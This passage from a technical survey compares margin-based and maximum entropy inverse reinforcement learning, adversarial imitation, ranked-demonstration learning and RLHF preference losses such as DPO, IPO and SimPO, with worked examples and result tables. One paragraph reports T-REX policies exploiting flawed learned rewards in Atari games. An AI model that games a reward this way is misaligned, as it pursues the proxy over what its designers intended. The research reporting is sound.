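Here dₖ is the share of discounted time that the demonstrator spends on each state-action pair, and d ranges over the shares that policies can produce. A linear program can search the resulting set of rewards without listing policies by using a value function as an upper bound on the best policy's return. Requiring the rewards to sum to one gives the declared losses a scale.

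Two imperfect drivers can together reveal more about the reward than either does alone. Suppose the weights on minutes (w₁) and turns (w₂) are non-negative and sum to one. The first driver takes a route that is two minutes slower but has one fewer turn, and loses at most 0.2. Then 2w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0.2, so w₁ is at most 0.4. The second driver takes a route that is one minute faster but has one more turn, and loses at most 0.4. Then w₂ − w₁ ≤ 0.4, so w₁ is at least 0.3. If the true value of w₁ is 0.35, both drivers chose the worse route, but their choices still limit w₁ to between 0.3 and 0.4.

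Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees that hold as long as the declared levels do not exclude the true rewards. Both limit the largest loss that the truly optimal policy could suffer under any accepted reward. This loss is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a low declared loss. It can also be small when every demonstrator is poor, provided that each seriously wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator whose declared level is close to her actual loss. Setting the levels high to be safe therefore weakens the guarantee.

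One paper compares its method with a maximum entropy learner that sets a fixed βₖ for each demonstrator from her declared level of suboptimality, then fits one reward to all the demonstrations. Its counterexample has two actions. One demonstrator takes the better action 95% of the time and has a declared level of 0.05. Many others always take the worse action and have a declared level of 1, which excludes no rewards. For any reward in the feasible set, the worse action's reward can exceed the better action's by at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The maximum entropy learner adds up the evidence from everyone, so even with β = 10 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for the rest, 204 bad demonstrators are enough to make it rate the worse action 0.5 higher. They would have no influence only if their β were exactly zero. Estimating β from the same choices would not help, because the likelihood is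 highest when the majority is treated as reliable.

The experiments also use systematic errors. In a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, each demonstrator walks past every shortcut she does not know about. The researchers measured how much value the optimal policy loses under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
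| Each knows one shortcut more than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different shortcut | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knows a different shortcut, 19 out of 20 walk past any given entrance, and the maximum entropy learner treats this as a preference against the shortcut. The feasible-set method does much better, but it still needs each shortcut to be known to at least one demonstrator.

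The comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraints. Kim and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and β = 1 for every demonstrator. With ε = 0.1, a reward that is at most 0.1 on every state-action pair satisfies all the constraints, whatever the demonstrators do. Among the rewards that satisfy the constraints, the method chooses one that maximises the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline policy, and this step may account for much of its success. The maximum entropy learner was also at a disadvantage, because its rewards had to sum to one, so it could not rescale them to make up for a poor choice of β.

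In a second experiment, a small language model learned to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The feasible-set method scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool in 70% of cases on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. But the feasible-set method also received a baseline answer containing only "unknown" calls, which was direct evidence that the word was bad.

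### Closer to slack than to a likelihood

Kim and colleagues present their method as an alternative to likelihoods, and its constraint closely resembles the one in maximum margin planning:

margin: w · f(demonstration) + ζ ≥ max over y of [w · f(y) + L(y)]

bounded suboptimality: r · dₖ + εₖ ≥ max over d of r · d

The declared level εₖ replaces the slack variable ζ, and the disagreement loss disappears. The main difference is that the margin program optimises ζ and penalises it, whereas a person sets εₖ beforehand and any loss up to that level incurs no penalty. The neural network version is even closer to the margin program because it penalises violations with a squared hinge.

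The constraint does not depend on how errors are distributed, although the set of accepted rewards resembles a posterior that gives them all equal weight. One commuter might take route B on a random 30% of mornings, and another only when it rains, which is also 30% of mornings. Both lose the same amount on average, so the method treats them alike, and it gives no probability that either will take route B tomorrow.

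An upper limit on the commuter's loss leaves open whether her habitual detour makes her worse off. If the learner is told that she loses at most 2 per trip, then w₁ + w₂ is at most 2, which allows both (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, −1). *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines a feasible set for a demonstrator whose loss has known lower and upper limits. If the commuter loses between 1 and 2 on every trip, then w₁ + w₂ must be between 1 and 2. The learner can now infer that the extra minute and turn together make her worse off, although she chose them every morning. A ranking of the two routes could supply similar information, but the range or ranking has to come from a source other than her driving.

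## Why probabilistic models displaced margin methods

Kim and colleagues describe maximum causal entropy IRL as a standard baseline, and other recent papers also start from maximum entropy. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists margin-based, Bayesian and adversarial methods and adopts maximum entropy. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) builds on maximum entropy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to games with very large numbers of similar agents, and *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to payment fraud. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still calls margin approaches "highly effective" when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives.

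J. Andrew Bagnell co-wrote both the 2006 paper on maximum margin planning and the 2008 paper on maximum entropy, so the shift was not a contest between rival groups. In 2009 he also published the journal account of LEARCH, a margin method.

Some of the reasons for the shift are documented. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses maximum entropy because a distribution over trajectories can accommodate suboptimal experts and random environments. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) cite the same two benefits in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The argument about suboptimal experts holds against the plain hinge, but maximum margin planning also allows for imperfect experts by using slack. The papers on constraints and mean-field games cite ambiguity instead. This is a weaker reason because maximum entropy still leaves the reward ambiguous, as Fu, Luo and Levine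 (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Other likely causes concern what researchers could build on a likelihood.

### Hidden variables

A likelihood can handle a missing fact by summing over its possible values. Suppose a navigation system does not know where the commuter is going. For each possible destination g, the maximum entropy backward pass gives a total Z_g(s) for every junction s. In a deterministic road network, the probability of the route she has driven so far is then

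exp(reward so far) × Z_g(current junction) / Z_g(start).

Bayes' theorem turns these probabilities into a forecast of the destination. Suppose the office and the gym are equally likely beforehand, and the model gives her first turn a probability of 70% if she is going to the office and 10% if she is going to the gym. After that turn, the probability that she is going to the office rises to 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%.

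The same idea works in training. If the records don't show whether the commuter had a child to drop off at school, the gradient for each trip is an average of the gradients for the two cases, weighted by how probable each case is given her route.

Maximum margin planning has no such weights. Its scores for the office and the gym come from separate planning problems, and the hinge loss does not put them on a common scale. A margin learner could choose the highest-scoring explanation for each trip and train as if it were true, but it would ignore the others. Neither approach has a convex objective in general when some variables are hidden.

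*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes a similar obstacle for moment matching, which also works without a likelihood. The learner cannot evaluate the quantities it must match if they depend on a context it does not observe, so the paper adapts the method. Hidden variables are therefore a plausible cause of the shift, but this is an inference. Neither Wulfmeier and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues lists them among the advantages of maximum entropy.

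### Training neural networks

Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that computes a reward r(s) for each state. If θ stands for the network's parameters, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

Σ [demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s] × ∇r(s),

where the sum runs over all states and ∇r(s) is the gradient of the reward with respect to θ. The backward and forward passes supply the expected visits, just as they do for a linear reward. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, does the rest.

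Suppose the commuter takes route A on 7 of 10 trips, and an untrained network gives both routes the same reward. Road segments only on A get a signal of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, segments only on B get −0.2, and shared segments get zero. Training raises the reward of the A-only segments and lowers that of the B-only segments until the model predicts A 70% of the time.

Wulfmeier and colleagues give as one reason for using maximum entropy that the objective is "fully differentiable with respect to the network weights". But a hinge loss can also train a network, using the demonstration's visits minus those of the best loss-augmented path as its signal. The Google Maps study trained neural-network rewards this way, although the probabilistic methods predicted routes better. The hinge has corners, but so do the rectified linear units in Wulfmeier and colleagues' network, which output zero for negative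 inputs and increase linearly for positive ones.

The plain hinge gives a rougher training signal than the likelihood. With a required margin of 1, its average push on the commuter's score gap is 0.4 upwards until the gap reaches 1, then 0.3 downwards. The likelihood's push is 0.7 − P(A), which shrinks smoothly to zero as P(A) approaches 0.7. The squared hinge's push also shrinks smoothly, so the likelihood's smoother signal is only a small advantage over the 2006 experiments.

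The experiments in the 2015 paper used simulated grids, with demonstrators who took random actions 30% of the time. In one task, every cell was red or blue, and a cell's reward was positive if the 3×3 block centered on it contained exactly four blue cells, negative if it contained exactly five, and zero otherwise. The deep method recovered this reward accurately, while linear maximum entropy and Levine and colleagues' Gaussian process method did much worse. On an easier task, the deep method needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to do equally well. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not compare the deep method with a margin method, so their results are stronger evidence for nonlinear rewards than for likelihoods.

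### Estimating the sum from samples

Wulfmeier and colleagues' method solves the whole MDP at every training step. This is practical on a small grid, but not for a robot arm with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics. Finn, Levine and Abbeel's *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) instead estimates the partition function from sampled paths. If a policy draws M paths, and path y has probability q(y), then

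Z ≈ (1/M) × Σ exp(reward(yⱼ)) / q(yⱼ).

Dividing by q(y) corrects for paths that the policy samples too often. The same weights, exp(reward)/q(y), give an estimate of the expected feature counts, and therefore of the gradient.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the policy that draws the samples. Suppose the current reward puts route A ahead of route B by 0.85, so the true model gives A a probability of 70%. If the policy draws A only 10% of the time, each A sample has a weight of 10 and each B sample a weight of about 0.47. Ten draws with one A and nine Bs give the correct estimate of 70%. But about 35% of the time, ten draws contain no A, and the estimate is zero. The ideal policy would draw each path with its probability under the model, which would make all the weights equal.

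Guided cost learning alternates between two updates. It changes the reward to make the demonstrations more probable relative to the samples, then moves the policy towards paths that score well under the new reward. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this method extended maximum entropy IRL to high-dimensional continuous problems. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that the method requires dynamics that a series of fitted linear models can approximate well.

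Sampling is better suited to estimating the sum over paths in maximum entropy methods than the maximum over paths in margin methods. If the samples miss the best path, the hinge loss comes out too low, and a demonstration may wrongly appear to meet its margin. However, a margin learner could train a policy by reinforcement learning instead of using a planner. Ho and Ermon report that earlier work had already scaled feature matching, which has no likelihood, to problems with hundreds of observation dimensions by training neural-network policies. Published work documents that sampling helped maximum entropy methods scale, but it is an inference that this gave them a decisive advantage over margin methods.

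### Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness to the reward at each step, and Fu and colleagues write its objective as

E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ)))].

When route A scores 0.85 higher than route B, an agent trained with an entropy bonus H(p) takes A with the probability p that maximises 0.85p + H(p). The derivative is 0.85 − ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.70. The maximum entropy model assumes the commuter takes A with the same probability, whereas an agent trained without the bonus would always take A. Researchers can therefore use the same algorithm to train a policy for a known reward and to predict behaviour while they learn an unknown one.

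Fu and colleagues say that this framework turns reward learning into a maximum likelihood problem and connects it to the training of generative models, which learn to produce realistic data. They describe this link as an advantage. The growth of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning presumably drew other researchers towards the same model.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls maximum causal entropy IRL nearly equivalent to a standard family of economic choice models. In those models, the value of each option includes a random term that only the person choosing can see, and she picks the option with the highest total value. If the random terms follow an extreme-value distribution, her choice probabilities match the Boltzmann formula. Economists can therefore fit the same equations without assuming that she ever makes a mistake.

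### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon asked why a learner that only needs to imitate should learn a reward at all. They started from maximum causal entropy IRL, added a penalty ψ on the cost function, and proved that learning a cost and then training a policy on it gives the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π).

Here ρ_π(s, a) is the discounted number of times the learner takes action a in state s, ρ_E is the same for the demonstrator, and ψ*, which is derived from the penalty, measures how far apart the two are. With no penalty, the learner must match the demonstrator on every state-action pair, while a penalty that permits only weighted sums of features gives Abbeel and Ng's feature matching plus an entropy term.

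Ho and Ermon designed a penalty that lets a classifier measure the difference between the learner's behavior and the demonstrator's. This classifier, called the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. Training repeatedly samples trips from the learner's policy, updates the discriminator, and improves the policy using log D as the cost.

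If the commuter takes route A 70% of the time and the learner takes it 50% of the time, the best discriminator gives A a value of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7), or about 0.42, and B a value of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63. The cost of A is then 0.41 lower than that of B, so the learner moves towards A. When the learner also reaches 70%, the discriminator gives both routes a value of one half and the difference in cost vanishes, so the learner has copied the commuter's behaviour but has not kept a reward.

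On demanding simulated control tasks, Ho and Ermon's method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on a walking humanoid it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested. On a four-legged robot, two methods whose cost functions were limited to weighted sums of features did worse than random actions. Ho and Ermon attribute this to the restricted set of cost functions, not the lack of a likelihood. They gave the entropy term a weight of zero on eight of the nine tasks, so maximum entropy was used to derive the method but played little part in the results. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) calls their paper "perhaps one of the most influential" and lists several methods that follow its design.

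Fu and colleagues restored the reward by giving the discriminator an exponential form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

In their version, a high D means the action probably came from the demonstrator. At the optimum, exp(f) equals the demonstrator's probability for the action. For the commuter, f is ln 0.7 for A and ln 0.3 for B. The difference, 0.85, is the score gap that maximum likelihood finds.

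In longer tasks, f mixes an action's immediate reward with its later consequences, so it may mislead a learner when the environment changes. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, preserves the best policy in the original environment but can change it in a new one. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g(s) and a term of this kind. They prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant in suitable deterministic environments where that reward depends only on the state. Their method imitated about as well as Ho and Ermon's on unchanged tasks and did much better when the dynamics changed. The demonstrators were policies trained on the true reward, so these tests provide little evidence about seriously suboptimal experts.

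### Moment matching without a likelihood

Later work on adversarial imitation partly abandoned the likelihood, again with Bagnell as a co-author. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, treat imitation as a game over moments, which are averages of some function along a trajectory. Feature counts are an example. A discriminator picks the function f on which learner and demonstrator differ most, and the learner adjusts its policy to reduce

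average of f along the learner's trips − average of f along the demonstrator's trips.

If the candidate reward functions include the true one, a learner whose expected return is close to the demonstrator's under every candidate must do nearly as well as the demonstrator under the true reward. This extends Abbeel and Ng's guarantee beyond rewards that are weighted sums of features.

The difference is linear in f, so plain averages are enough to estimate it. Some likelihood-related methods must also estimate the average of exp(f), which is much harder. Suppose f is 10 on one step in a thousand and zero on the rest. The average of f is 0.01, while the average of exp(f) is about 23. A sample of 100 steps misses the rare value about 90% of the time, and the estimates are then 0 and 1. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this difficulty may explain why ValueDICE, an earlier method, sometimes did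 worse than copying the expert's actions.

They also prove how errors accumulate over a task of T steps. If the learner can practise in the environment and match rewards to within ε per step, its total loss grows in proportion to εT. If it can only study recorded demonstrations, the loss can grow in proportion to εT², because an early mistake may lead to states that no demonstration covers. For a task of 100 steps, εT² is 100 times εT.

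Moment matching shows that a modern imitation method can have strong guarantees without assigning a probability to any path. It is not a return to maximum margin planning, though, because it has no disagreement loss or required margin, and it compares average performance instead of ranking individual plans.

### Margin losses on delivery routes

Margin losses remained in use in inverse optimisation, a branch of operations research that infers costs from observed decisions. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) proposed the augmented suboptimality loss for this task. This loss is the plain hinge of maximum margin planning, with a distance between decisions as the disagreement loss. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues confirm that the two methods are equivalent when the weights have a Euclidean penalty, the distance counts the choices on which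 two decisions differ, and the features are linear in the decision.

They derived the loss geometrically. The weights that make every observed decision optimal form a cone, and they choose its "incenter", the direction furthest in angle from the cone's boundary. Errors in the data tilt the boundary, and the incenter is the direction that stays inside the cone under the largest tilt. For a commuter who takes route A once, the cone is the half-plane w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, and its incenter points along (1, 1), the same direction that maximizing the margin gives. This justifies the choice without a prior, although recording turns in tenths would still change the direction. Adding slack to allow for inconsistent decisions then produces the loss.

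Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, tested an extended version on data from a 2021 Amazon competition to predict the order in which experienced drivers made their deliveries. Amazon supplied 6,112 training routes from five US metropolitan areas and 3,072 test routes. Because Amazon had blurred the exact locations, the researchers learned the cost of moving between delivery zones. In each training step, they added 1 to the cost of every link the driver had used, subtracted 1 from the cost of every other link, and ran a standard solver to find the cheapest tour. This builds the disagreement loss into the costs, so the solver needs no modification.

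A general version of the method scored 0.0535, where lower is better, which would have placed it 11th against the competition's 48 finalists. A tailored version scored 0.0302, which would have placed it second. The tailored version also used a different training algorithm and hand-set penalties based on patterns in Amazon's zone labels, so the learned costs alone do not explain its higher rank. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues say that the competition's IRL entries performed poorly, and attribute this to the difficulty of dynamic programming on such large problems. The entries differed in many other ways, so the ranking is not a controlled comparison of loss functions.

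### One best plan or a sum over all plans

Delivery tours show the main computational advantage of margin methods. A dynamic program must track which zones the driver has already visited, and 50 zones have about 10¹⁵ possible subsets. A solver that searches only for the best tour can rule out large groups of tours once it has proved that none of them is the best. Computing the partition function doesn't allow this shortcut, because suboptimal tours still add to the sum.

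The gap is narrower on a road network. With positive costs, Dijkstra's algorithm processes each link at most once to find the best routes to a destination. The maximum entropy backward pass processes every link repeatedly, for at least as many rounds as there are segments in the longest trip.

| Method | Main work in each training step |
|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning and augmented suboptimality loss | Find one best plan under altered costs |
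| Maximum entropy with a known MDP | Sum over all plans in a backward and a forward pass |
| Guided cost learning | Sample paths, weight them and improve the sampling policy |
| Adversarial imitation | Sample paths, update the discriminator and improve the policy |

Margin methods lose their advantage when no fast planner exists. A margin learner for a robot with unknown dynamics would also have to train a policy by trial and error, which is slow. Ho and Ermon found that imitating an expert took about as much interaction with the environment as training that expert from its true reward. This may be why margin losses persist in routing, where good solvers are available, while other methods have largely replaced them in robot control. That explanation is an inference from the methods' computing requirements and does not appear in any of these papers.

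## Hinge losses in ranking and preference learning

The methods so far compare a demonstration with every other plan, so they need either a planner or a sum over plans. Learning is much simpler when a person says which of two items is better. The commuter might say she prefers route A to route B, even if she takes B every morning out of habit.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives the general form of most losses for pairwise preference data. They average ℓ(d) over all pairs, where d is the score of the preferred item minus the score of the other. A margin learner uses the hinge loss, ℓ(d) = max(0, 1 − d). A probabilistic learner uses the logistic loss, ℓ(d) = log(1 + exp(−d)), which is the negative log-likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. With two items per pair, the probabilistic learner's partition function has two terms and the margin learner's search for the best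 alternative has one candidate, so the two families need about the same computation and differ only in the shape of ℓ.

Both losses are much older than their use in language models. Bradley and Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, trace the use of margins in ranking to Herbrich and colleagues, who applied support vector machines to ranked data in 2000, and to Joachims, who trained search engines on click records in 2002. A ranking support vector machine is maximum margin planning in which the required margin is 1 and the rejected item in each pair is the only alternative.

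### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Rankings are especially useful when all the demonstrations are poor. Suppose the commuter records drives of 30, 27 and 24 minutes and ranks the shorter ones higher. A learner that assumes her drives are nearly optimal will look for a reward that justifies them, but one that uses the ranking will infer that shorter drives are better and prefer a 20-minute route she has never driven.

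Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a method called T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. A neural network assigns a reward to each observation, and a trajectory's score is the sum of its rewards. The network is trained on pairs of trajectories with the logistic loss, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that maximises the learned reward. Training the reward requires neither a model of the environment nor a record of the demonstrator's actions. A reward of zero everywhere would make every pair a tie, so any strict ranking rules it out.

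A dozen demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues trained on thousands of pairs of short clips. They gave each clip the rank of the trajectory it came from. Some pairs are mislabeled because a bad trajectory can contain a good clip, but the large number of pairs compensates for this noise.

They tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained game-playing programs. The true game scores determined the ranking, but the network never saw the scores. The table compares T-REX with the best demonstration and with Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation method on five of the games:

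| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 0.28 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |

T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than twice as high in four. The imitation method was not given the ranking, so the comparison is more evidence of the value of that extra information than of a flaw in adversarial training.

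The learned rewards were less reliable than the scores suggest. In Q*bert, the reward predicted the true scores of new trajectories poorly, and the policy succeeded by repeatedly tricking an enemy into jumping off the edge. In Pong, the reward favoured long games over winning ones. Brown and colleagues chose the clips so that the clip from the better trajectory never started earlier than the clip from the worse one. This encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses, which suits most of these games but not every task.

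With demonstrations from human novices, T-REX beat the best human run in three of five games. It also tolerated ranking errors. On a simulated hopping robot, it performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Paid online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations from videos with 63% to 88% accuracy, and T-REX trained on their labels still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

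These results do not favour the logistic loss over the hinge, because Brown and colleagues tested only the logistic, although their general formula allows any binary classification loss. Later methods kept the logistic loss. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) replaces the human ranking with one generated by injecting noise, and *TROFI* (2025) uses the same loss to learn from recorded data alone.

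### One pair and a divided preference

To compare the losses directly, suppose a share p of people prefer item A to item B, and the model can choose any score gap d between them. The logistic loss is lowest at the log-odds,

d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The hinge gives a gap of 1 for every p between one half and one, as in the example of the commuter's two routes. A squared loss with a target gap of c, (d − c)², gives d = c(2p − 1), which is the same gap as the squared hinge gives when c is 1. A fourth option is a logistic loss with a target margin m, log(1 + exp(m − d)). For a single pair, this is the softmax-margin loss with a disagreement loss of m.

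With c = 1 and m = 1, the fitted gaps are:

| Loss | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.41 | 2.20 | No finite value |
| Logistic with a margin | 0.73 | 3.10 | No finite value |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Squared | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The Bradley–Terry formula recovers the correct frequency p only from the plain logistic gap. With the margin, it gives 68% instead of 60%, and 96% instead of 90%. With the squared loss, p can also be recovered from the gap if c is known.

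The last column matters most in practice because data sets of language-model answers often contain a single label for each pair, so every preference looks unanimous. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that a learner may wrongly conclude that p = 1, in which case the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap.

Suppose 70% of raters would prefer the first of two answers, but only one rater labels the pair. A model flexible enough to score each answer separately will score that rater's choice higher. A second rater agrees with the first with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If logistic training has pushed the gap between the scores to 5, the model predicts agreement with 99% confidence, and its average log score on the second rater is −2.11. A hinge loss that stops widening the gap at 1 implies 73% confidence and an average log score of −0.73. Stopping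 there avoids most of this loss in score, but the result is still slightly worse than a coin flip, which scores −0.69. The best gap here is about 0.32, but the hinge loss does not lead the learner to it.

The hinge loss stops widening the reward gap between two answers once the gap reaches the margin. This loses information when the model shares what it learns across similar pairs. If a thousand similar pairs have one label each, and 70% of the labels favour the same kind of answer, the logistic loss recovers the 70%, while the hinge loss does not. Designers can also limit the reward gap under the logistic loss by, for example, ending training early or penalising large weights.

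### Losses for language models

Developers use preference data to make language models more helpful and less harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximise

E[r(y)] − τ × KL(π, π_ref).

Here r(y) is the reward of answer y, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model. The second term penalises departures from the reference model, and τ sets its strength. (Most papers write β for τ, but it is not the inverse temperature of the earlier sections.) The best policy has a Boltzmann form:

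π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ).

Rafailov and colleagues used this formula in 2023 to skip the separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The constant contains the partition function, and it cancels when we subtract the reward of one answer from that of another. If w is the preferred answer and l is the rejected one, the score gap is τρ, where

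ρ = log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)).

The language model's own probabilities thus act as a reward, and ordinary supervised training can fit them. The method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and several related methods use other losses:

| Method | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | max(0, m − log π(w) + log π(l)) − λ log π(target answer) |
| RRHF | max(0, s(l) − s(w)), plus a supervised term |
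| DPO | −log σ(τρ) |
| IPO | (ρ − 1/(2τ))² |
| SimPO | −log σ(τ log π(w)/length(w) − τ log π(l)/length(l) − m) |

In this table, σ is the logistic function and s is a score based on the answer's likelihood. SLiC-HF is a hinge loss with an extra term, weighted by λ, that keeps the model close to good example answers. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives the gradients of this loss and shows that once the margin is met, only the extra term still changes the model. RRHF sets the margin to zero, so a tie satisfies it.

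With τ = 0.1, DPO fits a 70% preference at ρ = 8.5, so training must multiply the ratio π(w)/π(l) by about 4,800. IPO fits the same preference at ρ = 2, which multiplies the ratio by about 7. Even a unanimous preference only brings ρ to IPO's target gap of 1/(2τ) = 5, which multiplies the ratio by about 150. Under DPO, a unanimous preference pushes the rejected answer's probability towards zero, however strong the penalty τ is.

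Supporters of the hinge and squared losses also claim that these losses are more general. *Cal-DPO* (2024) notes that SLiC and IPO do not require preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Both methods still give each answer a single score, so they cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

*SimPO* (2024), by Meng, Xia and Chen, drops the reference model, divides each log probability by the answer's length and adds a target margin. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes the result as a shifted Bradley–Terry probability, σ(d − m), where d is the difference in scores and m is the margin. This is incomplete as a probability model because, with equal scores and m = 1, each answer wins with probability 27%, which leaves 46% unaccounted for. The missing 46% could be the probability of a tie, but the training pairs contain no ties.

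*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes DPO as also having a margin. In its account, the DPO loss is a smoothed hinge on log π(w) − log π(l), where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, and the required margin is the reference model's value of this difference. That margin can be negative. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 5, a model that favours it by only 4 exceeds the margin but still ranks the pair wrongly. The smoothed loss still has a gradient toward the correct ranking, but the gradient is very small when τ is large. The paper proposes losses whose margins cannot be negative.

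Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO, IPO and the hinge part of SLiC as members of one family, with the loss f(τρ) for a convex function f. The choice of f affects how firmly training holds the model near the reference. Close to the reference model, where ρ is near zero, any smooth member of the family behaves like the squared loss with a penalty strength of

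τ × |f″(0)/f′(0)|.

The ratio of derivatives is 1 for the squared loss (x − 1)² and one half for the logistic loss, so DPO needs about twice the τ to have the same effect at the start of training. The difference grows farther from the starting point, because the logistic loss keeps pushing the gap up, while the hinge loss stops and the squared loss pushes it back down. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with three answers that people always rank in the same order. The logistic loss drives the model towards giving only the top answer, but the hinge and squared losses do not. They add that real preferences are almost never so consistent, and that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well when preferences are less consistent.

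### Comparing the losses directly

In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested the hinge and logistic losses on the same data. They trained a 770-million-parameter language model on summarising Reddit posts and answering users in a dialogue. They used three losses: DPO's logistic loss, a hinge on the same score gap, and a hinge on the plain log probabilities, as in SLiC.

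The training pairs came from three sources. The first was the original human comparisons. The second was answers sampled from the starting model, which a separate reward model then compared. The third also used the reward model for labels, but selected answers to resemble those of the best policy. A larger language model, PaLM 2-L, judged how often the trained model's answers beat the reference texts:

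| Task and source of pairs | Logistic | Hinge, same gap | Hinge, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human comparisons | 67.7% | 66.6% | 60.5% |
| Summaries, starting model | 69.0% | 68.5% | 67.3% |
| Summaries, selected answers | 71.9% | 70.8% | 69.3% |
| Dialogue, human comparisons | 24.0% | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| Dialogue, starting model | 39.6% | 36.0% | 30.7% |
| Dialogue, selected answers | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.6% |

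The logistic loss beat the hinge loss applied to the same gap in all six rows, by 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points. Under a second judge, a reward model not used in training, each loss did better in three rows. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two losses perform similarly. Their human raters compared the sources of pairs within each loss, so the ratings do not show which loss is better.

Other design decisions mattered more than the choice of loss. Changing the source of the dialogue pairs raised the logistic loss's win rate by up to 17 points, and measuring the score gap relative to the starting model raised the hinge loss's win rate by 1 to 7 points. Liu and colleagues used the same scale for the score gap with every loss, which may have favoured one of them.

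Tang and colleagues avoided that problem by trying many values of τ for each loss. They compared six losses on summarisation, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. As training moved the models away from their starting point, quality rose and then fell, with similar curves and about equally high peaks for all six losses. The squared loss and the squared hinge peaked at a τ of about 1, while most of the others needed about 10. They also had PaLM 2 judge 2,000 summaries, and the losses again differed little. They conclude that choosing the right τ is more important than choosing the loss.

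The SimPO paper reports that SimPO consistently outperforms earlier methods. SimPO differs from DPO in three ways, so its overall lead does not show how much the margin alone contributes.

### Adaptive margins since 2025

Recent work has moved towards margins that vary from pair to pair. *AMaPO* (2025) argues that any fixed margin is either too large for pairs the model already ranks correctly or too small for pairs it ranks wrongly. With a logistic loss, the gradient on a pair has magnitude σ(m − d), where m is the margin and d is the preferred item's score minus the other's. If the model ranks a pair correctly by 2, raising the margin from 0 to 2 raises the gradient from 0.12 to 0.50, which wastes training effort. If it ranks a pair wrongly by 1, the same change raises the gradient from 0.73 to 0.95, which is useful. AMaPO therefore adapts the margin to whether the model ranks the pair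 correctly.

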